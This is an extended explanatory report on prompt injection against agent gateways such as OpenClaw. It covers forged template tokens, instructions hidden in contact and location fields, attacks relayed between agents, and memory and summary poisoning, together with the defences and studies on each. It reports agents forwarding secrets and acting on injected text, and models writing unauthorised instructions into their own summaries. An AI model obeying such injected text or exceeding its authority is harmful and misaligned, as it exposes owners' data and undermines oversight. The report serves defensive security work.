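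Adding a sentence to the system prompt that told the model to treat the user message as data cut the plain-text attack's success rate to 4.1 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.0 percent on Ministral 3 8B. The forged turn still succeeded in 98.3 and 99.0 percent of cases, and removing the reserved tokens lowered those rates to 50.0 and 23.3 percent. An operator who relies on such a sentence therefore has a particular reason to fix the tokenizer too.

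The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, so neither gives a general figure for how much the reserved token helps an attack. In both, the effect varied widely between models, and many attacks still worked without the token.

### Removing, escaping and separate encoding

OpenClaw deletes the written forms of common special tokens from fetched pages, emails, files and incoming chat messages before they reach the model. Its list covers the markers of several model families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. This approach works with any model server, but it only removes markers that are on the list. Chang and colleagues found that injections with slightly altered markers still worked better than plain-text injections on the three models they tested.

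Deleting or replacing text also damages legitimate messages. A programmer might ask an assistant to explain a chat template or find an error in one. Yang and colleagues built 200 such tasks, in which the model had to copy, count or edit markers. The models got 2.2 percent right when the software deleted the markers, and about 24 percent when it escaped them by substituting similar-looking characters. They got 8.5 percent right with no protection, partly because copying a marker could end the model's own reply.

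Many tokenizers have an option that encodes the characters of a reserved token as ordinary text. It applies only to tokens that the model's configuration declares special, and many configurations leave out the markers around tool calls and results, even though hostile text often reaches an agent through a tool. In Yang and colleagues' audit, 56.6 percent of tokenizers could still produce a reserved token from typed text with the option on. The share was 85 percent for Qwen's tokenizers and zero for Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in the configurations of 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models.

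Yang and colleagues propose a more thorough method. The software encodes message content with a copy of the tokenizer that has no written forms for the reserved tokens, and inserts the template's own markers directly as numbers, so no typed text can produce a reserved token. Ordinary prompts were encoded exactly as before, and the models got 59.9 percent of the marker tasks right. Only someone who controls the encoding can use this method, so Ana's colleague could use it with a model on his own server but not with a hosted one that accepts only text.

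This guarantee covers only the tokens and doesn't extend to the model's behaviour. When Yang and colleagues removed the reserved tokens from forged system messages, the characters remained inside the live user message, and the average attack success rate rose from 46.9 to 68.0 percent. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, an attacker who could search for alternative spellings came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the success rate without any defence.

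Ordinary words can also imitate a conversation. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (Chen and Yao, 2024) describes a version that uses everyday speaker names instead of template markers. *enclawed* (2026), a proposal for hardening assistant gateways, puts a visible note before any line of outside text that begins with a role name, to mark the line as quoted for the model. Its developers don't promise complete protection.

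### Instructions in a contact's name

An attacker may not need to imitate a template if the gateway mixes a stranger's words into the owner's message. *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, a June 2026 study by the security company Imperva, found that OpenClaw did this with contact cards and shared locations. On a phone, these are separate objects with named fields. OpenClaw flattened them into the message text without marking the words for the model as possibly chosen by a stranger.

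Suppose someone sends Ana a contact card for a caterer, and she passes it to her assistant to look up the business. Her phone shows only the start of a long name, but the assistant receives all of it. OpenClaw enclosed the contact details in symbols that it also allowed inside a name, so the model couldn't reliably identify where the name ended.

Imperva hid an instruction to download and run a script in three places: a contact's name, the name in a vCard (a common file format for contacts) and the label on a shared location. The model followed it each time. The script only created an empty file, as proof that it had run. The same kind of instruction failed when hidden in an image, and Imperva suggests that models have had more training against attacks in images than in these less common objects.

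That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Imperva named only one model, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave no success rate or number of attempts, so the results show that the attack could work but not how often. Familiarity also wasn't the only difference between the image and the other objects, since the model had to read the instruction from a picture.

In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw began putting free text from contacts, vCards and locations into a separate block of "untrusted metadata", according to its release notes. The same release began treating group names and participants' labels similarly.

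### Boundary markers

When Imperva ran its tests, OpenClaw put markers around fetched web pages to show the model where untrusted content began and ended, but it didn't put them around contacts and locations. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw also puts markers around text from attached documents. A few settings turn the markers off for webhooks and scheduled jobs, and OpenClaw advises operators to use these settings only for brief debugging.

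Markers help a model distinguish the text of an email from the owner's request to summarise it. But if the markers are always the same, an attacker can write a false closing marker. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes cryptographic signatures to prevent this. A simpler method is to choose new markers at random each time, as *No More, No Less* (2026) did in tests of command-line agents. An attacker who writes the text in advance then can't know which marker to copy.

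Even a marker that nobody can forge only gives the model information, which the model may ignore. *No More, No Less* used a security policy that forbade the agent from following instructions inside the markers, and the paper notes that the defence "relies on the agent respecting the policy". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that, for any marking that leaves the original text recoverable, a model could exist that reacts to marked text exactly as it would to unmarked text. An agent built on such a model can leak data however good the markers are. An agent whose model never obeys marked text is secure under the paper's definition, but the proof can't establish whether a given model behaves that way.

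Developers can also train a model to recognise boundaries. *LTBD* (2026) did this with three small models and then attacked them with forged boundary markers. The highest attack success rate was 0 percent on two models and 0.48 percent on the third. These are strong, but the attacks used the same five forgery patterns as the training, so the results show less about patterns the models had never seen.

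### Structured fields

The untrusted metadata block in OpenClaw's fix also labels each piece of text. When the project was called Clawdbot, its *Channel location parsing* documentation showed a place's name on the same line as its coordinates, with any caption on the next line. In the current OpenClaw version, only the coordinates appear in the message body. The name, address and caption go into the metadata block as JSON, a standard format for named fields.

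If the venue sends a location pin, the model now receives the pin's label as the "name" of a place, not as a continuation of Ana's sentence. JSON requires certain characters inside a value to be escaped, so an ordinary program can tell where the name ends. A language model doesn't apply that rule strictly and may still follow an instruction in the "name" field.

The new block, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a separate channel, is separate from the message body. OpenClaw still stores it inside the user message, as it does the sender's details, so the label reaches the model under the user role. Imperva published no test of the new format, so how much it lowers the risk is unknown.

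Structured fields also let a gateway leave out data that the assistant doesn't need. To work out how far the venue is from the station, the assistant needs the coordinates but not the label. If the gateway omits the label, the assistant can't follow any instruction written in it. The gateway can't omit the label when Ana wants to know what it says.

None of these defences addresses a believable request that doesn't imitate the prompt's structure. In research that The Hacker News reported alongside Imperva's, the security company Varonis posed as a team lead dealing with an emergency and sent an ordinary email from an outside address to a test agent built on OpenClaw. The agent forwarded mock passwords and access keys, even when instructed to verify senders first.

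### No common format for message objects

In June 2026, Imperva said that no standard governed how assistants turn message objects into model input. It contrasted this with tools, which many developers connect to models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The vCard standard defines a name field, but not how software should present the name to a model. OpenClaw devised its own format, and Imperva saw other assistants, which it didn't name, flatten message objects in a similar way.

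A standard could require developers to record who wrote each field and to treat the field as untrusted unless they have a reason to trust it. The default matters because someone will eventually forget a label. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed systems that track where data comes from and found that none of them fully specified how provenance is first assigned. The deployed version of one system, FIDES, treats unlabeled data as trusted.

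The survey also found that these systems generally trust whatever the main user enters. The contact card shows the risk, since Ana shares the card but a stranger wrote the name on it. A standard would need to distinguish the person who sent an object from the people who filled in its fields. Developers can make that distinction before a standard exists by listing which fields of each object a stranger can write and checking how those fields reach the model.

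## Passing messages between sessions and agents

Suppose Ana's colleague splits her assistant into two agents. The chat agent answers people in the workshop group but can't open Ana's files, while the office agent can search the files and send documents. When Ana asks for the floor plan in the group, the chat agent has to pass her request to the office agent, so one model writes a prompt for another.

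To pass that prompt to the office agent, the gateway has to give it a role. The system and tool roles fit it as poorly as they fit Ben's requests, and the assistant role would present it as the office agent's own words, so only the user role is left. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) adds that model providers' interfaces expect user and assistant turns to alternate. The office agent therefore receives the chat agent's message under the same label as a message from Ana.

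### How OpenClaw stored relayed messages

OpenClaw treated this as a security flaw of high severity. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026), an advisory published on 18 February with the number GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645, it affected versions up to 2026.2.12. In those versions, a relayed message took this path:

1. An agent called the sessions_send tool with a message for another session.
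2. The gateway stored the message in the other session's transcript under the user role, without recording where it came from.
3. The receiving agent ran and acted on the message.
4. On later turns, the gateway rebuilt the history from the transcript, and the message appeared there as an ordinary user request.

The missing record could mislead the receiving model and any program that read the transcript. It could also mislead the software that saves memories from a session, which might store another agent's instruction as something the user said.

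To use the flaw, an outsider first had to influence an agent that had the tool, for example through a hostile web page. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, the outsider could then put instructions into every session that agent was allowed to message.

OpenClaw's fix, released in version 2026.2.13, kept the role and added information around it.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
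|---|---|---|
| Role in the transcript | User | User |
| Record of origin | None | A provenance field with the value "inter_session", which can also name the source session, channel and tool |
| What the model reads on later turns | The message alone | A visible marker, then the message |
| Software that saves memories | Treats the message as the user's | Skips the message |

The gateway adds the marker each time it rebuilds the history but doesn't write it to the transcript. An investigator reading the transcript therefore has to check the provenance field, while the model's input includes the marker but not the field. The field has two other values, one for outside users and one for the gateway's own messages.

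According to OpenClaw's *Session tools*, the marker now also states that the message isn't from the user, and the receiving agent should treat it as data that arrived through a tool. The February fix's tests check that the software stores the field and adds the marker, but they can't show whether the marker affects a model's behavior.

### Why the role can't decide who has authority

The advisory recommended that operators who couldn't update immediately restrict the tool, and it added a general warning: "Do not use role alone as an authority boundary". The warning still applies after the fix, because Ana's request, Ben's request and the chat agent's message all have the user role. A program that releases a file whenever the latest message has that role would release it for any of the three. The program also has to check the provenance field.

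Recording provenance doesn't restrict anything unless the software checks it before acting. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) examined OpenClaw's code as of 27 April and found that its approval step for shell commands depended on the tool, not on where the data came from. The gateway could therefore record that a message came from another agent without using that fact to decide whether a command should run.

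*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* proposes tagging every piece of text that enters the model's context with its provenance, and permitting tool use based on the verified origin of the instruction. This would be a real boundary, but the software would have to identify which instruction led to a tool call. If the office agent reads six messages and then sends a file, the gateway can't determine which message led it to do so. The gateway could apply the limits of the least trusted message, but it would then sometimes refuse Ana's own requests.

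### A provenance field that clients could fill in themselves

The same analysis argued that nobody could spoof the new field, because the gateway accepts only three values for it. But that check can't establish that a permitted value is true.

GitHub's *Gateway chat.send ACP-only provenance guard could be bypassed by client identity spoofing* (31 March 2026) describes a flaw in a related set of fields. The gateway reserved some provenance fields for the ACP bridge, a component that connects other software to the gateway, but it relied on the identity a client provided when connecting to recognize the bridge. Any logged-in operator client could claim to be the bridge and set the reserved fields.

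VulnCheck's *Client Identity Spoofing in chat.send Gateway Provenance Guard* rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10 (high) and classes it as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.24. Since version 2026.3.28, the gateway has required a verified scope (a permission tied to the client's login) before it accepts these fields.

False provenance can do more damage than missing provenance because programs and investigators have a reason to believe it. A gateway should therefore write the provenance record itself, using the login it has verified and its own data on which session called a tool. In OpenClaw's sessions_send, for example, the agent supplies the message and the destination, and the gateway fills in the source.

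An agent that can run shell commands may also be able to send messages through the command-line program meant for operators. Such a message would not carry the agent's provenance. OpenClaw's command line now refuses to send messages from an agent's shell, but OpenClaw describes this check as a guard against accidental loss of attribution, not as authentication.

The gateway also has to control where a message goes. GitLab's *OpenClaw Hook Session Key Override Enables Targeted Cross-Session Routing* (2026) describes a February flaw that let an outside program with a valid token choose which session received its message. The token authorized the program to notify the gateway, but not to send messages into Ana's session.

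### The confused deputy

Suppose Ben asks in the group for Ana's client list. The chat agent can't open her files, so it can't leak the list by itself. But it can ask the office agent, which can open them, to send the list to the group. If the office agent mistakes the message for a request from Ana, Ben gets the list, even though neither agent has exceeded its permissions.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by N. Hardy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites that article in its study of agent frameworks. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. Here the deputy is the office agent, which uses Ana's authority for Ben.

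Ben could make the request more convincing by writing that Ana has already agreed. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points out that an agent may forward a forged claim of authority even if its own system prompt is intact. The office agent would then receive the claim from an agent it normally works with. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the failure depends on the receiving agent treating the request as authorized.

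*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for a payment, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had only asked it to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the instruction. The service can check who is calling but has no way to detect that a stranger's email caused the call. To prevent this, the request has to include the limit on the original task.

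A similar failure happened on a private OpenClaw gateway with ten agents, some of which talk to the owner's family and friends. According to *Agent-to-Agent Communications*, the gateway's documentation, a restricted agent sent a request to the main agent, which used its access to the owner's email and exposed private messages to the restricted agent's session. The owner disabled messaging between agents and later restored it with more controls, including provenance marks, privacy instructions and tighter limits on tools and commands.

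The setup passed a series of tests in March 2026, but these provide little evidence about the main agent. In the three tests that tried to get private data or run a command through it, the restricted agent refused to pass the request on, so the request never reached the main agent. The ban on email tools applies to the restricted agents, whereas in the incident the main agent had used its own access. According to the documentation, a restricted agent could still persuade the main agent to share private data, but the risk is low.

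OpenClaw's session tools now address part of the problem. When one agent gives another a task, the task keeps its original requester by default. OpenClaw also separately tracks who wrote a message, whose authority applies and who approved an action. If Ben asks for the client list, the gateway can limit the office agent's work to what Ben is allowed to do. This doesn't help if Ana asks the chat agent to deal with an email that contains a stranger's instructions. The gateway would correctly record Ana as the requester, and the stranger's instructions would be passed on under her authority.

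Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes a stricter design for its coding tool. The software tells the receiving model that a message came from another session, and such a message never counts as the user's consent. If the requested work needs a permission the receiving session lacks, the user sees the usual permission prompt. Claude is also instructed not to ask another session for something its own session has blocked. The prompt is the most dependable of these measures because the software enforces it, but it applies only to actions the receiving session doesn't already allow.

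### Messaging that is on by default

Because OpenClaw assumes one trust boundary per gateway, it lets agents outside a sandbox read and message each other's sessions by default. OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), a February advisory, noted that session tools could reach further than some operators intended when users weren't equally trusted. OpenClaw's documentation from that month gave a narrower default, "tree", which roughly limits a session to itself and the sessions it started. The default is now "all", one of four levels listed in OpenClaw's *Configuration — cross-agent, session, and subagent tools*.

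| Visibility setting | Sessions that an agent's session tools can reach |
|---|---|
| self | Only the current session |
| tree | The current session and those it started; from the main session, all of the same agent's sessions |
| agent | All sessions of the same agent, which may include conversations with other people |
| all (default) | Every session on the gateway |

Giving each sender a separate session doesn't change these levels, so an agent with the default setting can still look up both Ana's and Ben's conversations with its tools.

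Operators can also turn off messaging between agents or limit it to agents on a general list, which must include both the sender and the receiver. Even then, sessions that an agent started itself can remain reachable. A second list names the agents to which a particular agent may send requests. If this second list is empty, it blocks ordinary messages to other agents, but an empty general list allows them. An operator could easily get this wrong.

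Ana's colleague could set visibility to "agent" and let the chat agent send requests only to the office agent. The chat agent could then ask for the floor plan and receive the reply without being able to read the office agent's history. OpenClaw warns that the office agent can still disclose data or act on the request, so the confused deputy problem remains.

A newer setting lets each session accept messages from other sessions always, never, or only after an authorised person approves them. By default, sessions always accept them, and agents can't change the setting through their session tools. Requiring approval would suit the office agent if requests are rare, but with dozens a day, Ana would probably start approving them without reading them.

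### Experiments with relayed attacks

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models would run a harmful program on a computer. Of 18 models, 17 did so at least once when the attacker asked directly, and 15 when the instruction was hidden in a document the agent retrieved. All 18 ran the program when one agent read the document and a second agent controlled the computer, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which had resisted the hidden instruction when a single agent did both jobs.

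The result suggests that splitting up the work can remove a refusal. A model counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded once in up to 18 attempts, so "all 18" doesn't mean that the attack always worked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than people. Their design can't quite establish this, because the second agent's only job was to follow the first agent's instructions, and it received the bare command without the surrounding text written to persuade a model.

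In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 variants each on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for attacks through tool output.

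Adding cryptographic signatures and a record of each message's earlier contributors cut the rate for messages between agents to 2.8 percent, but left the rate for tool output at 43 percent. Paul and Nandy attribute the drop to the signatures, which injected text can't forge, but this can't be the full explanation, since an agent that has been misled still signs its messages with a valid key. The record of contributors may account for more of the drop than the signatures, but Paul and Nandy didn't test it separately.

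Newer models vary widely in how well they resist relayed attacks. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) reports 144 trials of such an attack on multi-agent web-browsing systems, using four models. The attack succeeded in most runs with two of the models, in half with a third and in none with Claude 4.6, which usually warned about the suspicious instructions. Claude had recognised the first of the attacker's websites as unusual, and the paper leaves subtler versions of the attack to future work.

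Agents built by different companies can exchange tasks through the Agent2Agent protocol. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) uses the term "transitive" prompt injection for harmful input that spreads from one agent to the next. It also describes attackers who advertise a fake agent to receive other people's tasks. Verifying an agent's identity would help against fakes, but a genuine agent can still pass on harmful input it has read.

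The most recent experiment concerns false facts instead of instructions, so it falls slightly outside prompt injection. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records in a store of files that always held the genuine record too, then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 180 questions about fictional events. The main model sometimes searched the files itself and sometimes had to rely on a second agent. The table shows how many of the 180 answers followed the forgery.

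| Product and forgery | Main model alone | Cheaper model alone | Main model with a cheaper helper | Main model with an equally strong helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did little harm when the helper was as capable as the main model. With a cheaper helper, the system made many of the mistakes a weaker reader makes. Strong models weren't always safe without a helper either. When there were several forged documents, Codex's main model followed the forgery 99 times by itself and 122 times with a cheaper helper.

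In Claude Code, the researchers could read what the helper reported. The forged documents lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The main model detected the omission in all 180 cases when it read the files itself, but the helper's report mentioned it in only 96. The main model gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the other 84. A summary can thus lose the detail that would have made a reader suspicious, and a provenance field that names the helper doesn't restore it.

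Explicit instructions planted in the files failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, which suggests that current models resist obvious injections better than believable records. The role didn't help against those records. In a separate simulation, models accepted the same forged report in 85 percent of cases when it arrived as a helper's tool result and in 46 percent when it arrived as a message from another agent. A false record does damage even if the model treats it only as information. The attack failed in a code repository, where the main model could easily check the original. For a request with real consequences, the office agent should likewise open the source itself instead of relying on the chat agent's account of it.

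## Handling memory and summaries that outlast the conversation

During a task, the office agent can still open the email that the chat agent described. A later session often has only a note. If the note contains a stranger's sentence without identifying the source, the model may read it weeks later as something it learned from Ana.

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into the assistant's lasting memory, where it can affect later sessions. Microsoft (2026) warns that the assistant then treats planted instructions as the user's own preferences. False facts reach the model by the same routes as injected instructions.

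### Four ways for text to come back

Suppose Ana's assistant reads an email stating that the venue has a new address for invoices, and the gateway gives the email the tool role. The table shows how that statement can return after the email has left the message history.

| Route | What the software keeps | How the source label can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | A short fact or preference | The model rewrites the sentence, and the entry has no field for its source |
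| Start-up file | Notes that the software loads into every new session | The sentence returns in the system prompt |
| Retrieved past chat | Passages from old conversations that resemble the new question | The passage returns without the messages that showed where it came from |
| Summary | A short version of older messages | The summary merges statements from different roles |

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) distinguishes assistants such as ChatGPT, whose model saves memories with a tool, from systems such as Mem0, in which a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. In both designs, the saved entry may be a paraphrase. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that when an agent rewrites a web page in its own words, the note reads like a harmless memory of the agent's, so a filter that inspects the wording finds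 nothing wrong.

Start-up files can give a sentence more authority as well as hide its source. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the files that OpenClaw puts into the system prompt when a session starts. These files hold the agent's instructions, its personality, facts about the owner, long-term notes and background tasks, and the agent can edit them during a session. If the agent copies the invoice address into its notes, the stranger's sentence moves from the tool role to the system role in the next session, without anyone forging a label.

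Operators should therefore treat these files as stored instructions and review changes to them as carefully as changes to the system prompt. They could also make the files read-only, but BestHub's *How Tiny Memory Files Turn AI Assistants into Hackable Backdoors* notes that this blocks legitimate updates too.

### When a summary replaces the messages

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the software has a model summarise the older messages and continues from the summary, a step called compaction.

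Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this step in nine coding agents. Five turn the conversation into plain text before summarising it, with a written label in front of each message. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field, which the message text can't change. Dabirsiaghi planted a false statement of the user's approval in material the agents read, and ran 15 trials per agent, spread over three models. The summary attributed the statement to the user in 87 to 100 percent of trials with the five plain-text agents, and in none with the other four.

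In a separate test, the rate for pi, one of the plain-text agents, was between 67 and 69 percent with models from three companies. The similar rates suggest that the main cause is pi's software and not a weakness of one model. Over five rounds of summarising, pi's summaries attributed the false approval to the user just as often at the end as at the beginning.

Agents didn't always act on a false approval in the summary. In a short session, an agent working from pi's summary ran the supposedly approved command in all five runs. In a session of about 263,000 tokens, the false approval was still in every summary, but the agent ran the command in only two of five runs. It also acted on a genuine approval in two of five runs at that length, so it had become more cautious without detecting the forgery.

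Dabirsiaghi also tried the attack on the complete pi program. The agent at first refused to run the command, but ran it after compaction in three of six sessions. It never ran the command in the five comparison sessions, where the web page lacked the false approval. In about half the attacks, the summary preserved the agent's earlier refusal. In further tests, where the agent had already inspected the material and explained its doubts, the attacks led to action in only 1 of 50 runs. Software that summarises a session should therefore keep the agent's refusals and the reasons for them.

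The most direct fix is to keep roles in separate fields when summarising, as four of the agents already do. Plain-text agents can instead escape any labels that appear inside messages. Dabirsiaghi built a program that compares each statement attributed to the user with what the user wrote. It caught 77 percent of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2 percent of legitimate content. A written warning to the summarising model stopped only about 13 to 25 percent.

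Bad instructions in a summary can come from the model itself as well as from outsiders. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's September disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into their own summaries.

### What agents remembered from background reading

OpenClaw can wake an agent at regular intervals to check email, messages or news feeds. Zhang and colleagues tested the version from 24 January 2026, in which these background runs shared a session with the owner's conversation by default. The chat window showed nothing unless the agent decided to alert the owner.

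The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They ran five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, and had them read misleading posts in the background. Some posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, others praised fictional financial services with hidden weaknesses, and others cited papers that don't exist. None of the posts gave the agents instructions.

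Personality made a large difference when the agents answered a related question in the same session. When the author was a moderator and every comment agreed, the bold agent followed the false claim in 61 percent of cases and the sceptical one in 17 percent. Agreement among the commenters influenced the agents more than the author's rank did.

The researchers then tested whether the claims lasted. They gave the agents unrelated tasks, had them save what they had learned, and asked them a related question in a new session. The table shows the averages without web search.

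| What the agent read | Request to save | Claim saved | Claim followed in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misleading post | None | 0% | 0% |
| One misleading post | Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| One misleading post | Explicit request | 91.1% | 75.6% |
| One misleading post among 20 | Explicit request | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The requests never mentioned the false claims, so an owner who says "save anything useful from today" may approve text they have never seen. The zero in the first row may not hold for long sessions, because some OpenClaw configurations save notes automatically before compacting the history.

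Web search helped only partly, reducing the 75.6 percent in the third row to 42.2 percent. Agents sometimes didn't use it, or used it and still trusted the post.

OpenClaw later began removing uneventful background replies from the transcript. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't fix the main problem, since content read in the background can still enter the session the owner uses. They propose separate sessions for background runs and source labels on memories, but didn't test either. Their results also come from a single small model, so other models may behave differently.

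### Stored text and changed actions

Studies of memory poisoning often report a single success rate, which may measure either how often the hostile text entered memory or how often it later changed what the assistant did. These rates differed for the finance questions in Zhang and colleagues' 20-post test. After an explicit request to save, the false claim entered memory in 60.0 percent of runs, and the agent later followed it in 33.3 percent. With five agents and three finance scenarios, these figures correspond to 9 and 5 runs out of 15.

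Four agents therefore had the false claim in memory but still gave sound advice. An owner would need to clean up all nine memories, because the claim could still mislead those four agents on a different question. Someone estimating the immediate harm would count only the five agents that gave bad advice. With web search, that number fell to three.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a July study by many of the same researchers, added a third measurement, whether the agent's reply revealed the change to its memory. The researchers trained a model to write emails that plant false memories, and sent one email per case to an agent's inbox. Five kinds of hand-written attack never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the trained model's attacks often did. The table shows the trained model's results against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 over 56 cases.

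| Situation | Stored | Hidden from the owner | Changed later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks email in the background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Owner asks it to check email | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Owner also asks what it did | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |

The false memory still changed later behaviour in nearly half the cases, although the owner's question looks like an almost complete defence in the last column. The question helps only if the owner reads the answer, recognises the problem and deletes the entry.

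The rates for later behaviour are also high partly because the researchers wrote 200 cases and kept only the 108 in which a false memory, inserted directly, changed what OpenClaw did. Their figures show how often an email can plant a memory that is known to work, and are less informative about arbitrary false statements.

Other studies found similar gaps. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked five agent designs and reported that about 98 percent of planted memories were stored and about 60 percent activated. Pulipaka and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, using its own memory tool, saved only 6.5 percent of the false memories meant to influence its actions, but when they showed it such a memory during a related task, it acted on the memory 60 percent of the time.

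### Attacks on commercial assistants since 2024

The best-known early case is the "spAIware" demonstration against ChatGPT in September 2024. According to Live in the Future, it showed that planted memories survived new sessions and changes of device because OpenAI stored them on its servers. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites several demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini and describes such cases as surfacing briefly before a patch. After SafeBreach planted false memories in Gemini, Google improved its content classifier.

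These patches didn't end the problem. In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live web interfaces. ChatGPT saved the false memory in 24 cases, Claude in 24 and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these figures don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed. The figures also measure only whether the false memory was saved, not whether it affected later responses.

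Companies have used the technique for marketing. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 examples from 31 companies in 14 industries during a 60-day review. The companies hid instructions for the assistant's memory behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button put the company's text in the user's prompt, so it reached the assistant under the user role. These figures don't measure how many of the attempts planted memories or changed recommendations.

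### Comparing the controls

Asking Ana for confirmation before saving would let her catch the false invoice address before it does harm. None of these studies tested a confirmation prompt with real users. The closest evidence is the July test, in which asking the agent what it had done exposed most of the changes. But the model wrote those answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gave no sign of the attack in 25 percent of cases, so the gateway should write the confirmation prompt itself and show the exact entry and its source.

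An automatic check can also decide what to save. Torres and colleagues combined a saving policy with a second check when the agent retrieves a memory, and report a large fall in attack success with little loss of usefulness. The second check matters because, as *MemPoison* (2026) found, some entries look harmless alone and cause damage only when combined with others or in a particular situation. Existing detectors may not be enough for either check. In the July study, a filter for incoming email missed about 92 percent of the attacks.

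Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions that tell the model not to save memories from outside content. An automatically refined version reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false memories from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but the rate rose to 64.6 percent when the attacker could adapt to the defence. Simpler instructions combined with markers around the outside content kept Kimi's rate at about 3 percent even against an adaptive attacker, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved more than half of the false memories. With the instructions alone, users could still directly ask the model to save something.

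Source labels on each entry help only if the software uses them well. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) ranked memories from untrusted channels lower in search results and found no significant difference compared with no defence (p = 0.80). A false memory that closely matches the question can still rank near the top. The paper suggests using labels to reserve space for memories instead of lowering their scores, but does not implement this. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes a stricter rule, in which the software records an entry's origin and the agent cannot give the entry more authority by rewriting it.

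Separate stores for each sender would keep Ben's statements out of Ana's memory, but separate sessions wouldn't if they all load the same notes. Separate stores also wouldn't stop the false invoice address, because Ana's assistant reads that email while working for her. I found no published test of separate stores, and *MemPoison* leaves access control to future work.

Expiry dates limit how long an undetected entry can do damage. Piet and colleagues found that planted memories could still work after 100 ordinary sessions, so waiting for them to fade isn't a defence. I found no tests of expiry dates either. An expiry date should count from when the text first arrived, because an entry that the agent keeps rewriting could otherwise never expire. But Ana's real preferences would expire too, unless she could mark them as permanent.

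Owners need to review and delete saved entries to repair a memory, but this is a weak first defence. Microsoft's Copilot shows its saved facts in a list, while Piet and colleagues note that some other memory systems give users no way to inspect their contents. None of the studies measured how often owners find a planted entry. Deletion also has to cover summaries and start-up files that repeat the entry. The gateway should log deletions, since an intruder could delete entries to hide what happened.

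The strongest measured protection comes from restricting the memory system as a whole. Without defences, Piet and colleagues' attacks on an email assistant succeeded in up to 85 percent of cases with GPT-5-mini and up to 100 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four defences cut these rates to between 0 and 5 percent in most configurations, and the most restrictive reached 0 percent in all. The loss of usefulness varied widely, because some tasks need the information that a defence withholds.

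### Would confirmation make memory useless?

People want an assistant with memory so that they don't have to repeat themselves. If Ana had to approve every entry, she would probably switch the feature off or approve entries without reading them. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every entry, but most entries don't need approval.

When Ana types that she prefers morning meetings, the gateway can identify her as the author and save the preference without asking. It should ask her when an entry draws on an email, a web page or another person's message and could affect payments, recipients, permissions or commands. The new invoice address meets both conditions. Less important facts from these sources can wait in a weekly list, outside the assistant's memory, until Ana accepts them.

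This has to depend on where the text came from, not on who asked the assistant to save it. In the background-reading experiment, the user asked the assistant to save the memory, but the false claim came from a stranger's post. The software can't always tell which text the model drew on. If Ana's assistant reads an email and then writes a note, the gateway may have to treat the whole note as outside material. This would produce some unnecessary questions, though far fewer than asking about every memory.

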